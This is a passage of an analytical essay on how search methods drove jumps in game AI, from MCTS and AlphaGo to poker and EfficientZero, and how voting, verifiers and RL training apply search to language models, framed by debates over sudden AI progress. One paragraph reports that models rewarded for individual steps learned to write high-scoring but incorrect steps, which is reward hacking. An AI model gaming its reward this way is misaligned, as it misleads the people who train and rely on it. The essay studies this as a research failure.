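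For every move in its tree, the program records how many simulated games have gone through that move and how many of them it won. It then repeats four steps until its time runs out:

1. Selection: starting from the current position, it follows the highest-scoring move at each point until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds that position to the tree.
3. Simulation: it plays quick, partly random moves from there to the end of the game.
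4. Backup: it adds the result to the record of every move it followed on the way down.

The score used for selection has to favour moves that have done well without neglecting moves that the program has hardly tried. A formula by Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, known as UCT, does this by adding a bonus for uncertainty:

score = W/N + C × √(ln T / N)

N is the number of simulated games in which the program tried the move, W is the number of those games it won, T is the total number of games simulated from that position, and C is a constant the programmer chooses.

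Suppose a program has simulated 100 games from a position, and C is 0.5. It won 48 of 80 games with move A and 10 of 20 with move B. Move A scores 0.60 + 0.12 = 0.72, while move B scores 0.50 + 0.24 = 0.74, so the program tries B next despite its worse record. If B loses, its score falls to 0.71 and the program goes back to A. Most of the computation therefore goes to the best moves, but a few unlucky games don't rule out a good one. If C is large enough, UCT eventually finds the best move, though this can take too long to be practical.

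Faster hardware was now useful, because more simulations made the estimates more accurate and the tree deeper. Simulations could also run in parallel on many processors, and MoGo, a leading program, ran on 800 cores of a Dutch supercomputer. This is less efficient than running the same number one after another, because simulations running at the same time can't use each other's results. Even so, Pascutto's *Trends and Observations in Computer Go* calls this the first time that a Go program's strength grew with its hardware. A 2013 survey by Grace found that making the hardware six times faster added around 260 Elo points for programs of middling strength, or about 100 points per doubling, and considerably less for stronger ones. A few years earlier, a doubling had added almost nothing.

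The UCT formula mattered less than one might expect. MoGo played best with C set to zero, which removes the bonus. It didn't need the bonus because it used another technique, RAVE, which judges a move by every simulated game in which the player made it at any point, not just those in which it came next. In an example from Gelly and colleagues, a move has been tried as the next move only once, and lost, but Black won seven of the nine games in which it was played at any point. The pooled figure can mislead, because a good move now may be useless ten moves later, so the program relies on it less as direct evidence builds up. Gelly and Silver (2011), in *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go*, describe two such extensions to the basic method. With both, MoGo became the first program to reach dan level on a 9-by-9 board.

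On the full board, the best program's rank rose nine places in five years, from 6 kyu to 4 dan by about 2011. Zen, the best program at that point, was in the top 5% of roughly 30,000 ranked players on KGS. According to *Computers are very good at the game of Go*, Zen went from 1 dan in 2009 to 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. Programs also began to beat professionals with fewer handicap stones. MoGo needed nine in 2008 but beat a top professional with seven in 2009. In March 2012 Zen beat Takemiya Masaki, another top professional, with four, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Zen Computer Go Program Beats Takemiya With Just 4 Stones* (2012).

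MCTS therefore mainly sped up progress rather than causing a sudden jump. Programs had been gaining almost no ranks a year, then gained nearly two a year for several years as they rose from 6 kyu to 4 dan. The method let programs make use of more hardware and better guesses about promising moves, and programmers spent years supplying both.

### What AlphaGo added

Progress slowed after 2012. By 2015 the best established programs were at about 6 dan, only one rank above Zen's rank in 2012. They still relied on patterns, some written by hand and some taken from expert games, to guess which moves were worth examining, and on rough simulated games to judge who was winning.

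*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. AlphaGo uses one neural network, the policy network, to suggest moves and another, the value network, to evaluate positions. DeepMind trained the policy network to predict human experts' moves and then improved it through games against itself. The value network learned to predict who would win such games. During a search, the policy network limits the tree to moves a strong player might consider. The value network estimates each side's chances in the positions the search reaches, and the program combines this estimate with the results of quick simulated games.

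In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, in all five formal games, though he won two of five faster, informal ones. It also won 99.8% of its games against other programs, which corresponds to a lead of about 1,080 Elo points. A chart from DeepMind (2017) shows a similar gap, with this version of AlphaGo at about 3,100 and the earlier program Crazy Stone at about 1,900.

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, gave the margins between programs in handicap stones at a conference in May 2017. As Okun reported, the version that beat Fan Hui could give four stones to Zen or Crazy Stone. The version that beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016 could give three stones to the Fan Hui version. A later version called Master, which won 60 straight online games against top professionals around the start of 2017, could give three stones to the Lee Sedol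 version. Adding these margins to the KGS ranks gives a rough history of the whole period.

| Date | Program | Handicap stones above the 1997 level |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Handtalk | 0 |
| 2006 | Best programs before MCTS | 0 |
| 2009 | Zen | 6 |
| 2010 | Zen | 8 |
| 2011 | Zen | 9 |
| 2012 | Zen | 10 |
| 2015 | Zen and Crazy Stone | 11 |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo, Fan Hui version | 15 |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo, Lee Sedol version | 18 |
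| January 2017 | AlphaGo Master | 21 |

The last rows are the least reliable. Silver warned that handicaps between programs may not match handicaps between people. Professional players suggested this might be because AlphaGo plays slackly when ahead. A version that starts with three extra stones may therefore waste them, which would make the gaps between versions look too large.

AlphaGo's first four-stone lead equalled 3.3 years of progress at the average rate from 2006 to 2015, when programs gained 11 stones in nine years. It equalled 2.4 years at the faster rate of 2006 to 2012 and 12 years at the slower rate of 2012 to 2015. Twelve years would count as a substantial discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard. The nine-year rate seems the fairest because it includes both a fast and a slow period, but someone who had followed computer Go only since 2012 could reasonably have been shocked.

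### Correcting for hardware, data and people

Just before the Lee Sedol match, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that much of AlphaGo's lead over other Go programs came from resources. His main evidence was DeepMind's own test of AlphaGo on different hardware. The smallest version used 48 CPUs and one GPU, a chip that runs neural networks quickly. It was only slightly stronger than the Go programs Crazy Stone and Zen, and may not have been stronger than the newest experimental version of Zen. The largest version used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, far more computing power than any earlier Go program he knew of.

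According to Brundage, the smallest version of AlphaGo rated around 2,200 and the largest well over 3,000. If Crazy Stone rated about 1,900, AlphaGo had roughly a quarter of its 1,200-point lead with one GPU, and extra hardware supplied the rest. These figures are approximate because the tests allowed different amounts of thinking time. Even a 300-point lead means the stronger player should win about 85% of the time.

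Brundage also pointed out that 15 to 20 people worked on AlphaGo, whereas Facebook's rival program, darkforest, had one or two. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo on a large collection of human games from KGS, and nobody yet knew how much the program depended on those games. He still thought the result was impressive, but less sudden than it looked. He thought small teams with small computers and large teams with huge ones set separate records, so AlphaGo's shouldn't be compared directly with Crazy Stone's.

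This correction is right about the size of the jump, but it's hard to tell how much came from the method and how much from the hardware. Brundage suggested running Crazy Stone or Zen on a similarly large cluster to see how much they would gain. Without that test, we can't tell whether older programs would have made good use of 280 GPUs. Later versions also needed much less hardware. Silver said Master used a tenth of the computation of the version that beat Lee Sedol, although it was much stronger. The large cluster therefore seems to have brought the victory forward by perhaps a year, and better networks would soon have made up for a smaller cluster.

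Brundage also drew a conclusion that supports people who expect jumps. Hardware alone had taken the same program from amateur to professional level, so if DeepMind had started the project ten or twenty years later, with much better hardware, the program might have gone from amateur to superhuman in a single step.

### Forecasts made beforehand

In 1997 the New York Times suggested that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go (quoted in Wei, *Notch one more for computers*). Shortly before AlphaGo, Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, told *Wired* that it would take another decade or so. DeepMind and others later cited such opinions to show how surprising AlphaGo was.

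Brundage considers this a selective account. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer, extended the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was only about one year too early. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, a researcher who had essentially solved a simpler form of poker, told Brundage that it would take five years at most. Around the same time, game AI specialists at a gathering generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress.

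Coulom and Yamashita may have reached such different answers because they were looking at different parts of the same trend. Top professionals are roughly 9 dan amateur on computer-go.info's scale. A straight line from 6 kyu in 2006 to 4 dan in 2011 reaches that level in about 2014, while a line through the slow years from 2012 to 2015 doesn't reach it until 2024. Yamashita made his forecast while progress was fast, and as Brundage notes, he would probably have predicted a later date if he had made it again in early 2015.

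Brundage also made his own forecast. He extrapolated the relationship between GPUs and Elo points in DeepMind's tests and found that more thinking time alone might raise AlphaGo's rating to about 3,500, which he considered roughly Lee Sedol's level. DeepMind was also improving the program, so he gave it a very good chance of beating him. DeepMind later gave the winning version a rating of 3,739.

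AlphaGo had weaker forerunners, as Christiano's view predicts. Programmers started trying modern neural networks in Go in late 2014. Facebook's program gained two or three ranks from them in a few months and reached a solid 5 dan, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached about 7 dan in January 2016. But these programs were much weaker than AlphaGo and came only months before it became known, or at about the same time. Anyone watching for a warning would have had about a year, and would have needed to realise that a company with far more money was working on the same idea.

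### Teaching a network with its own search

DeepMind answered Brundage's question about data in October 2017, when it announced AlphaGo Zero. The program learned only from games against itself, starting with random moves, and became stronger than every version of AlphaGo that had learned from human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* how search and training improved each other.

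AlphaGo Zero has a single network that takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses the probabilities in place of UCT's simpler bonus, so it first explores the moves with high probabilities. When it reaches a new position, it uses the network's estimate of the winner instead of playing the game out at random. After 1,600 simulations, the program chooses its move based on how often the search visited each one.

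Suppose the network gives a certain move a probability of 10%. The search finds that the move leads to good positions and spends 800 of its 1,600 simulations on it. In training games the program might then play the move half the time. Afterwards, training adjusts the network so that its probability for that move rises from 10% toward 50%, and so that its estimate of the winner moves closer to the actual result. The next round of games then uses the adjusted network. In mathematical terms, training reduces the quantity

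(z − v)² − Σ π ln p

together with a small penalty that discourages extreme settings in the network. Here z is the result of the game (+1 for a win and −1 for a loss), v is the network's prediction of it, π is the probability the search gave each move, and p is the probability the network gave it. The first part shrinks as the network gets better at predicting winners, and the second as it gets better at imitating the search.

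The first version of AlphaGo Zero trained for about three days and played 4.9 million games. It overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol after 36 hours, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. It used four of Google's TPU chips, while the older program used 48. A larger version trained for 40 days and beat Master by 89 games to 11. This larger version still needed to search when it played, and without search it would have been slightly weaker than the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui.

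Better network designs produced part of the improvement. When DeepMind trained four designs on the same set of games, a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about another 600. The combined gain roughly equalled the first AlphaGo's whole lead over Crazy Stone. The new designs also made the training loop more effective, but they weren't new search methods.

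The loop produced very fast learning, but its gains shrank with time. The smaller version went from random moves to surpassing the Lee Sedol version in a day and a half, while the larger one finished its 40 days about 1,450 points above the Lee Sedol version. The two networks differed in size, so one can't calculate an exact rate, but progress per day clearly fell. DeepMind then used almost the same method in AlphaZero, which learned chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go.

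### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky argues that AlphaGo Zero counts against Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge. ("Foom" is slang for a very sudden rise in an AI's abilities.) AlphaGo Zero used nothing people had learned about Go over centuries and played better without it. Hanson had also expected AI systems to depend on specialised parts from many companies, but one laboratory built AlphaGo Zero from a few simple components. Programs went from having little chance against professionals to being far better than any human in about two years, even though no AI was redesigning itself.

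Hanson replied that the argument was about whether one system could overtake the rest of the world on a range of tasks as broad as the whole economy. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression. AlphaGo Zero was another, and he saw no reason to think it would be the last one needed. In his experience, most practical problems require complicated combinations of tools, and managing that complexity is harder than finding the tools.

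Hanson's point about breadth seems right, since a program that plays only Go is little evidence of how many parts a business or a science requires. But he doesn't refute Yudkowsky's best point, which is that a general learning method made centuries of human expertise in Go unnecessary. Anyone who thinks expertise will prevent sudden progress in another field should be able to explain how that field differs from Go.

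Yudkowsky's point about speed is weaker, because the two years began very late in the development of Go programs. Zen had already beaten a top professional in 2012 when given a four-stone handicap. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs took over 30 years to go from human beginner level to superhuman play. Progress at the end was fast, but it built on a search method that programmers had been improving since 2006.

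DeepMind's lead didn't last long either, because the company had published its method. *Spatial Average Pooling for Computer Go* describes a Facebook program that used the same approach, trained for two weeks on 2,000 GPUs, and beat top Korean professionals 14–0. The program could still lose by misreading a ladder, a long capturing sequence that human players learn early. AlphaGo Zero had also learned ladders surprisingly late. A program can therefore be far better than people overall while lacking some basic skill.

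### Why chess was steadier

Chess programs improved by about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, according to AI Impacts' summary of Grace's 2013 survey. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against each other on standard hardware. The largest jump between 1984 and 2018 equalled four or five years of progress and came in 2007 or 2008, depending on the AI Impacts page.

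Part of that jump came from a change in the test hardware. In 2008 the association doubled the processor speed, quadrupled the number of cores, and moved to a 64-bit operating system. Grace reports that programs gained 120 points on average from the new machines, about 2.4 years of ordinary progress. A much stronger version of the program Rybka joined the list at the same time and accounts for much of the rest.

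The smooth overall trend may also hide uneven progress in software. Grace looked at another rating list, which allows comparisons on equal hardware, and found that nearly all the improvement since 2006 had come in one jump. Hardware kept improving in the meantime, so ratings that reflect both hardware and software can look steadier than progress in software alone.

Chess probably avoided a larger jump because almost from the start it had a search method that could use faster hardware, so there was never a large supply of computing power that programs could not use, as there was in Go before 2006. Chess computers' strength rose so regularly with their speed that in 1989 the computer scientist Feng-hsiung Hsu plotted the two on a graph and used it to predict what it would take to beat the world champion. His machine, IBM's Deep Blue, beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Pascutto remarks that nobody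 would have drawn such a graph for Go in 2006, because programs were so far behind, though Go eventually followed the same pattern.

The Swedish list never included AlphaZero, which ran on Google's own chips, so the list can't show how far AlphaZero was ahead of ordinary chess programs on ordinary computers.

### Two years in poker

In 2015 Claudico, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, lost a long match of heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em to four professionals. In this game two players hide their cards from each other and can bet as much as they have. In 2017 Claudico's successor, Libratus, beat four top professionals at the same game over 120,000 hands.

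Hidden cards make planning harder in poker than in Go. If a program bets only when it has a strong hand, its opponent will learn to fold, so the value of betting with a strong hand depends on how often the program would also bet with a weak one. To choose its best move, the program must therefore consider what it would do with cards it doesn't hold. Brown's *AI for Imperfect-Information Games* credits Libratus's success partly to new methods for planning in real time that handle this problem. It also describes Modicum, a later program that used these ideas to reach master level, though its developers built it with only a four-core processor and 16 gigabytes of memory. That such a small computer was enough suggests that the planning method itself mattered a great deal.

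Poker is good evidence that better planning can turn a losing program into a winning one in less than two years. But two matches don't establish an earlier trend, so they give little evidence of how many years of progress the jump represents. The jump may also be smaller than the change from defeat to victory suggests, because a slight advantage is enough to win a long match and a modest improvement can therefore reverse the result.

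### The dispute over EfficientZero

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued more directly about a jump. They were discussing EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from only about two hours of play. Relative to human performance on each game, its mean score was 2.7 times the previous record and its median score was 2.8 times the previous record.

EfficientZero built on MuZero, a DeepMind program that isn't given the rules of a game. MuZero learns a model of what each action leads to and uses MCTS to plan with it. It learns the model from only a few numbers at each step, such as the score and its estimate of future success. EfficientZero also compares its prediction of the next situation with what appears on the screen, which gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from at each step.

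In his discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky at first thought this might simply refute Christiano's view, because he considered such programs the closest thing to general AI. He argued that scores don't measure the jump well, and that a better measure is how much more practice the earlier method would need to catch up. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, guessed about four times as much. Christiano thought the true figure was probably higher.

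Christiano didn't find a fourfold gain very surprising. He guessed that earlier methods had improved fourfold in one year and twofold in the next, or about 2.8-fold a year on average. At that rate, a further fourfold gain equals 1.3 years of progress, and even a tenfold gain equals 2.2 years. He also noted that the previous record belonged to SPR, a program from a smaller academic group, and not to MuZero. SPR predicted the next situation in a more sophisticated way than MuZero but didn't use MCTS. Simply combining the two programs would have beaten the record by a good margin, and few people were trying.

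Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that EfficientZero's main idea seemed obvious and that people had discussed it around 2018. She wondered why DeepMind hadn't already tried it. Christiano answered that learning Atari games in two hours had little economic value, so DeepMind might not have put much effort into it. Yudkowsky replied that the last steps toward general AI might come from a similarly neglected area. Christiano accepted that his view depends on this being wrong. He expects far more people to be working on whatever leads to transformative AI than were working on language models in 2021. He said that his view would be seriously challenged if a clever idea from a neglected field led to a big commercial application.

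Christiano has the stronger argument about EfficientZero itself, though the earlier rates are his own guesses. But the example shows that a fairly obvious improvement to search can go unused for years, even when the leading laboratory has published the program it would improve.

### Fast games with clear winners

These games give search methods advantages that many real tasks don't. A Go program can play a complete game in seconds, and the result is certain. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, an average of about 19 per second. A company might wait two years to find out whether a strategy worked, and it couldn't go back and try a different one in the same market.

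Even random play gives a Go program something to learn from, because every game has a winner. Gelly and colleagues note that Monte Carlo methods work best when the average result of simulated games gives some indication of the result of perfect play. If a program tried to start a business by taking random actions, almost every attempt would fail, and the failures wouldn't show which first step was best. A language model's first guess is much better than random, which reduces this problem.

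Go programs can also compute exactly what each move does. This advantage may be less important, since MuZero and EfficientZero could plan without being given the rules, and Libratus without access to its opponent's cards. But Atari games keep score and restart instantly, and poker programs can deal themselves any number of hands. A program that plans a merger has to predict how people will react, with few chances to correct its predictions. Small errors in its model can also add up over a long plan, so searching further ahead may make the plan worse.

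EfficientZero may offer a way around the shortage of practice, because a program that learns enough from two hours of play doesn't need millions of games. But it still practised with a reliable score, and an open-ended task may not have one even after the work is finished.

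## Experiments that isolate the effect of search

Hardware, networks and training data all changed at the same time over the history of Go programs, so that history can't show exactly how much search contributed. Silver and colleagues at DeepMind measured it directly in an ablation of AlphaGo Zero, entering the finished network in a tournament in two forms. One searched for five seconds before each move, and the other played the move to which the network gave the highest probability, without looking ahead. The program was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it.

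With a lead of 2,130 Elo points, the searching version should lose only about one game in 200,000. No one can measure such a gap directly, so the estimate has to rely partly on games against programs of intermediate strength.

The test removed search from play but not from training. The network had spent 40 days learning to imitate its own searches, so its strength came from search even when it played without searching. But DeepMind had designed the network to guide a search, and a network designed to play without search might have done better.

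### What the gap is worth in training

Noam Brown, who helped build the poker program Libratus and later worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, estimates that AlphaGo Zero's network would need about 100,000 times as much training to play as well without search as it does with it. To check this estimate, we need to know how many Elo points a program gains from each tenfold increase in training compute.

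Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this for Hex, a game where two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. He used DeepMind's AlphaZero method to train about 200 networks, ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, on boards from 3-by-3 to 9-by-9. He saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training and had them play about 700 million games against each other. An existing program plays perfectly on boards this small, so he could also measure how far each network was from perfect play.

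The best networks gained 500 Elo points from every tenfold increase in training compute. At that rate, gaining 2,130 points would take about 18,000 times as much training compute, or about 25,000 times with the gap rounded to 2,200. Brown's figure implies about 430 points per tenfold increase, and that small difference in the rate changes the estimate fivefold. Both calculations assume that the gains stay constant through four or five tenfold increases, which is doubtful because AlphaGo Zero's gains shrank as training went on.

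Jones also varied how much search his trained networks used on the 9-by-9 board, from one position per move to 512. He found that a network with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well. He had expected test-time compute to improve play much less than the same amount of training compute, so he was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. He later reasoned that a search has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to prepare the network for every position.

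Jones's exchange rate allows a second check. AlphaGo Zero's smaller network ran 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds. If the larger network was half as fast, it ran about 10,000 in five seconds, whereas the version without search evaluated one position. At Jones's rate, 10,000 times as much search is equivalent to about 2,500 times as much training. The estimates therefore range from 2,500 to 100,000 times as much training, and no one has run the experiment in Go that would narrow this range. In language models, where effective compute may grow 15-fold a year, an innovation equivalent to that much extra training would bring 2.9 to 4.3 years of progress.

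*ELF OpenGo* (2019), which describes Facebook's copy of AlphaZero, reports that doubling the search still added about 200 Elo points to the finished program's rating.

### A smooth curve and a sudden jump

Jones didn't know beforehand whether strength would show "spikes", abrupt rises at some level of compute where a network learns an important idea. He found none. Very small networks played no better than chance, but above a minimum level of compute, strength rose steadily until play was nearly perfect. That minimum grew fourfold with each step up in board size. Jones warns that the lack of spikes may be peculiar to Hex, which has very simple rules. A 9-by-9 board also limits how strong a program can get, and one that already plays perfectly can't show a late spike.

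Strength can jump suddenly over time even if it scales smoothly with compute, as it does in Jones's graphs. A program that examines one position per move and one that examines 512 are at opposite ends of the same smooth curve, and a programmer who has just written the search code can go from one end to the other in an afternoon.

The size of the jump when search is first added depends on what else already exists. If DeepMind had built AlphaGo Zero's network before anyone had invented tree search, adding search would have raised the record by about 2,000 Elo points at once. But Go programmers had tree search from 2006 and strong networks only from late 2014, so they got the benefits of search gradually, as each improvement in the networks made search more useful.

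Language models developed in the opposite order. Companies first spent heavily on training large networks, then let them answer with very little search. In the lecture slides *RL for LLMs*, Brown (2026) notes that a ChatGPT answer without reasoning cost less than a penny even as training costs grew rapidly. There was plenty of room to spend more on each answer, as there had been in Go before 2006.

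The network also has to be good enough to benefit from search. In a 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown said that trying to build a reasoning model on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have achieved almost nothing. He compared it to asking a pigeon to think hard about chess. The interviewers point out that no one has tested this with an ablation. If Brown is right, a search method could be useless for years and then become valuable simply because the underlying models have improved.

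### Voting and checking

The simplest way for a language model to search is to write many answers to the same question. A program can then choose the most common answer, a method researchers call majority voting or self-consistency. According to Brown's slides, this raised the score of Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, from 33.6% to 50.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The gains stopped before 100 answers per question.

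They stopped because voting can only select the answer that the model gives most often. If a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and no wrong answer more than 20% of the time, voting will almost certainly be right with enough samples. But if it gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, more samples make voting more likely to be wrong. The score therefore approaches the share of questions on which the most common answer is right. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) likewise found that voting was nearly perfect on questions where most samples were right, and no better than picking at random where most were wrong.

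A reliable verifier removes this ceiling, because the right answer only has to appear once. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 250 independent attempts will succeed 92% of the time. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) tested this on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each. With 250 attempts per bug, at least one attempt worked for 56% of them. The best system using a single attempt had reached 43%, so a weaker model with enough attempts could beat the record without further training. A programmer would need good tests to pick out the attempt that worked.

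This curve is also smooth. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses how, for many sets of problems, the negative logarithm of the share solved falls by a constant proportion with every tenfold increase in attempts. If the bug results follow that pattern, 2,500 attempts would fix about 70% of the bugs and 25,000 about 80%. Extrapolating from two points is risky, but it shows how quickly the number of attempts needed for further progress rises. Going from one attempt to 250 adds 40 percentage points, and the next hundredfold increase would add about 24.

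Most verifiers are much less reliable than a set of software tests. *Large Language Monkeys* reports that without an automatic check, both voting and models trained to score answers stopped improving after several hundred samples. *FineVerify* (2026) compared ways of choosing among the same four attempts at questions that require long web searches. For one model, picking the attempt with the highest score achieved 59.5% on one benchmark, compared with 49.5% for voting, but 75.0% on another, compared with 78.1% for voting. Even a fairly good scoring method may therefore do worse than a simple vote when a model's attempts tend to agree on the right answer.

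### Searching one step at a time

A program can also check partial solutions, drop the bad ones and spend its remaining compute on the rest. This is closer to what a Go program does. A common version, beam search, keeps, for example, the four best partial solutions, writes several possible next steps for each, scores the results and again keeps the best four.

*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) gives an unusually well-controlled comparison because every method used the same language model, the same way of writing steps and, where it needed one, the same verifier.

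| Method | Score on MATH |
|---|---|
| One answer | 30.6% |
| Highest-scoring answer of 64 | 42.4% |
| Most common answer of 64 | 44.6% |
| Beam search over steps, keeping four | 51.8% |
| Adaptive search over steps | 55.2% |

Voting, the simplest form of search, accounted for 14 of the 24.6 points that the best method gained. Beam search added another 7.2 points by using the verifier earlier. The paper's own adaptive method added 3.4 more and called the verifier about 45 times per problem instead of 64. This looks like gradual progress, because each improvement helped and the cruder methods provided much of the gain. However, the model was weak by current standards and the problems had definite answers, so the proportions could differ elsewhere.

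Developers who expect to use a lot of search should also train their models differently. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) examines how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between training a model and sampling from it. Training takes about 6ND operations and sampling about 2Nk, where N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of training text and k is the number of samples. Halving N halves the compute needed for each sample, so the best choice is a smaller model trained on much more text than usual. A new search method may therefore give a first gain when developers add it to existing models and a second when they train new models to suit it.

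### How a reasoning model learns

A reasoning model does much of its searching inside one long answer. It tries an approach, checks the result, notices a mistake and tries something else. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, explains how to train such a model. The first version, R1-Zero, started from an ordinary language model and repeated the following steps:

1. Take 32 questions whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics, programming and logic.
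2. Have the model write 16 attempts at each question, with its reasoning first and its answer afterwards.
3. Reward an attempt if its final answer is right, with a further reward for using the required layout.
4. Compare each attempt with the other 15 attempts at the same question.
5. Adjust the model so that everything it wrote in the better attempts becomes more probable and everything it wrote in the worse ones less probable.

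The comparison in the fourth step produces a number called the advantage:

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the attempt's reward, m is the average reward of the 16 attempts, and s is their standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Suppose all 16 attempts use the right layout and four have the correct answer. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of +1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all 16 are incorrect, their rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the question.

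DeepSeek also limited how much one update could change the model, and penalised it for moving too far from a recent copy of itself. No one showed the model how to reason or graded its individual steps. After 10,400 rounds, its score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also became much longer, because longer reasoning more often led to a right answer and so to a reward. To make the reasoning easier to read, DeepSeek then built R1 itself by adding several thousand examples of clear reasoning and further rounds of training.

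Majority voting over 16 answers raised R1-Zero's score again, to 86.7%, removing about 40% of its remaining errors. Comparing several answers therefore still helped, even though the model already searched within each one. Stanford's *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, notes on a talk by Brown, explains that one long line of reasoning can build on its earlier results, while separate attempts can run at the same time but may all repeat the same mistake.

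R1-Zero's performance also made a small jump during training, and the cause is known. DeepSeek at first limited each answer to 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words). After 8,200 rounds of training, it doubled the limit without changing the training method, and both the length of the answers and the model's performance rose sharply. The model had learned to use more test-time compute than the old limit allowed, so some of the improvement came all at once when DeepSeek raised the limit.

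### The methods DeepSeek gave up

AlphaGo's success made tree search an obvious method to try in language models. DeepSeek tried it early in its work on R1 but gave it up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, summarises the reasons.

DeepSeek couldn't train a value model, like AlphaGo's value network, that judged half-finished reasoning well enough. As a result, search didn't produce better examples for the model to learn from, and the self-improvement loop that had worked for AlphaGo Zero never started. The search tree is also much wider than in Go, because a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each step.

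DeepSeek also tried rewarding individual steps instead of just the final answer. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step is correct. When another model judged the steps, R1's predecessors learned to write steps that scored highly whether or not they were correct, known as reward hacking.

These failures don't prove that tree search can't work in language models. *DeepSearch* (2025) puts MCTS into the training of a reasoning model by making each branch a whole step of reasoning instead of a single token. It also chooses the next branch to extend from anywhere in the tree, whereas a Go program starts each simulation from the current position. But the method that produced the first well-documented reasoning model was simpler than the one used in Go and needed only a reliable check on final answers. This is somewhat surprising if you expected the missing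 part to be a sophisticated planning algorithm.

### New abilities or better odds?

If a model learns from this kind of training to solve problems it couldn't solve before, repeating the training might take it far beyond human ability, as happened with AlphaGo Zero. If the training only makes the model more likely to give right answers it could already produce, the gains will run out once it gives those answers almost every time.

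*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared original models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check (RLVR). It counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts was right, a measure called pass@k. The trained models did better with one attempt, sometimes by nearly 30 percentage points, but the original models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one of these benchmarks, a 32-billion-parameter original model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version after 128 attempts.

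A made-up example shows how both results can be true. The original model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Training therefore raises the average single-attempt success rate from 5.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the original model will almost certainly solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model can still solve only A.

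To check that the original model wasn't just guessing correctly, Yue and colleagues read its reasoning for the 25 hardest problems it solved in a set of school mathematics questions. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They also found that the original models assigned quite high probabilities to the trained models' solutions, though this test covered only two problems. Training a small model on a stronger model's solutions did let it solve more problems, however many attempts it was allowed.

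Later studies have supported both sides. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report by practitioners, describes a test on 30 problems with 64 attempts at each. The original model solved 20 problems, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. The team cancelled a longer training run because of this result. According to the report, 30 problems are too few for a precise estimate, and a different training recipe might do better. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined the internal representations of models doing arithmetic and found that training changed which answers they gave but not how they represented errors.

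Yue's critics mostly argue that the training was too short or too narrow. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a line of work called ProRL, whose proponents argue that new solutions appear when a model trains for longer on unfamiliar kinds of task. According to the survey, most researchers now think that the outcome depends on the problem. Training makes answers more reliable on problems the model already solves, and may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability.

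The most informative reply is *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), because it follows individual problems instead of totals. After training, the model could solve a fair number of problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, but the total still fell because it could no longer solve an even larger number that the original had solved. A model trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts beat the original on hard benchmarks, even with 256 attempts.

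This shows that the decline Yue and colleagues found is partly a side effect of training too long on easy problems. It doesn't quite prove that the original model could never have found the new solutions, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts still has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. However many times a model fails, it might still have a very small chance of success.

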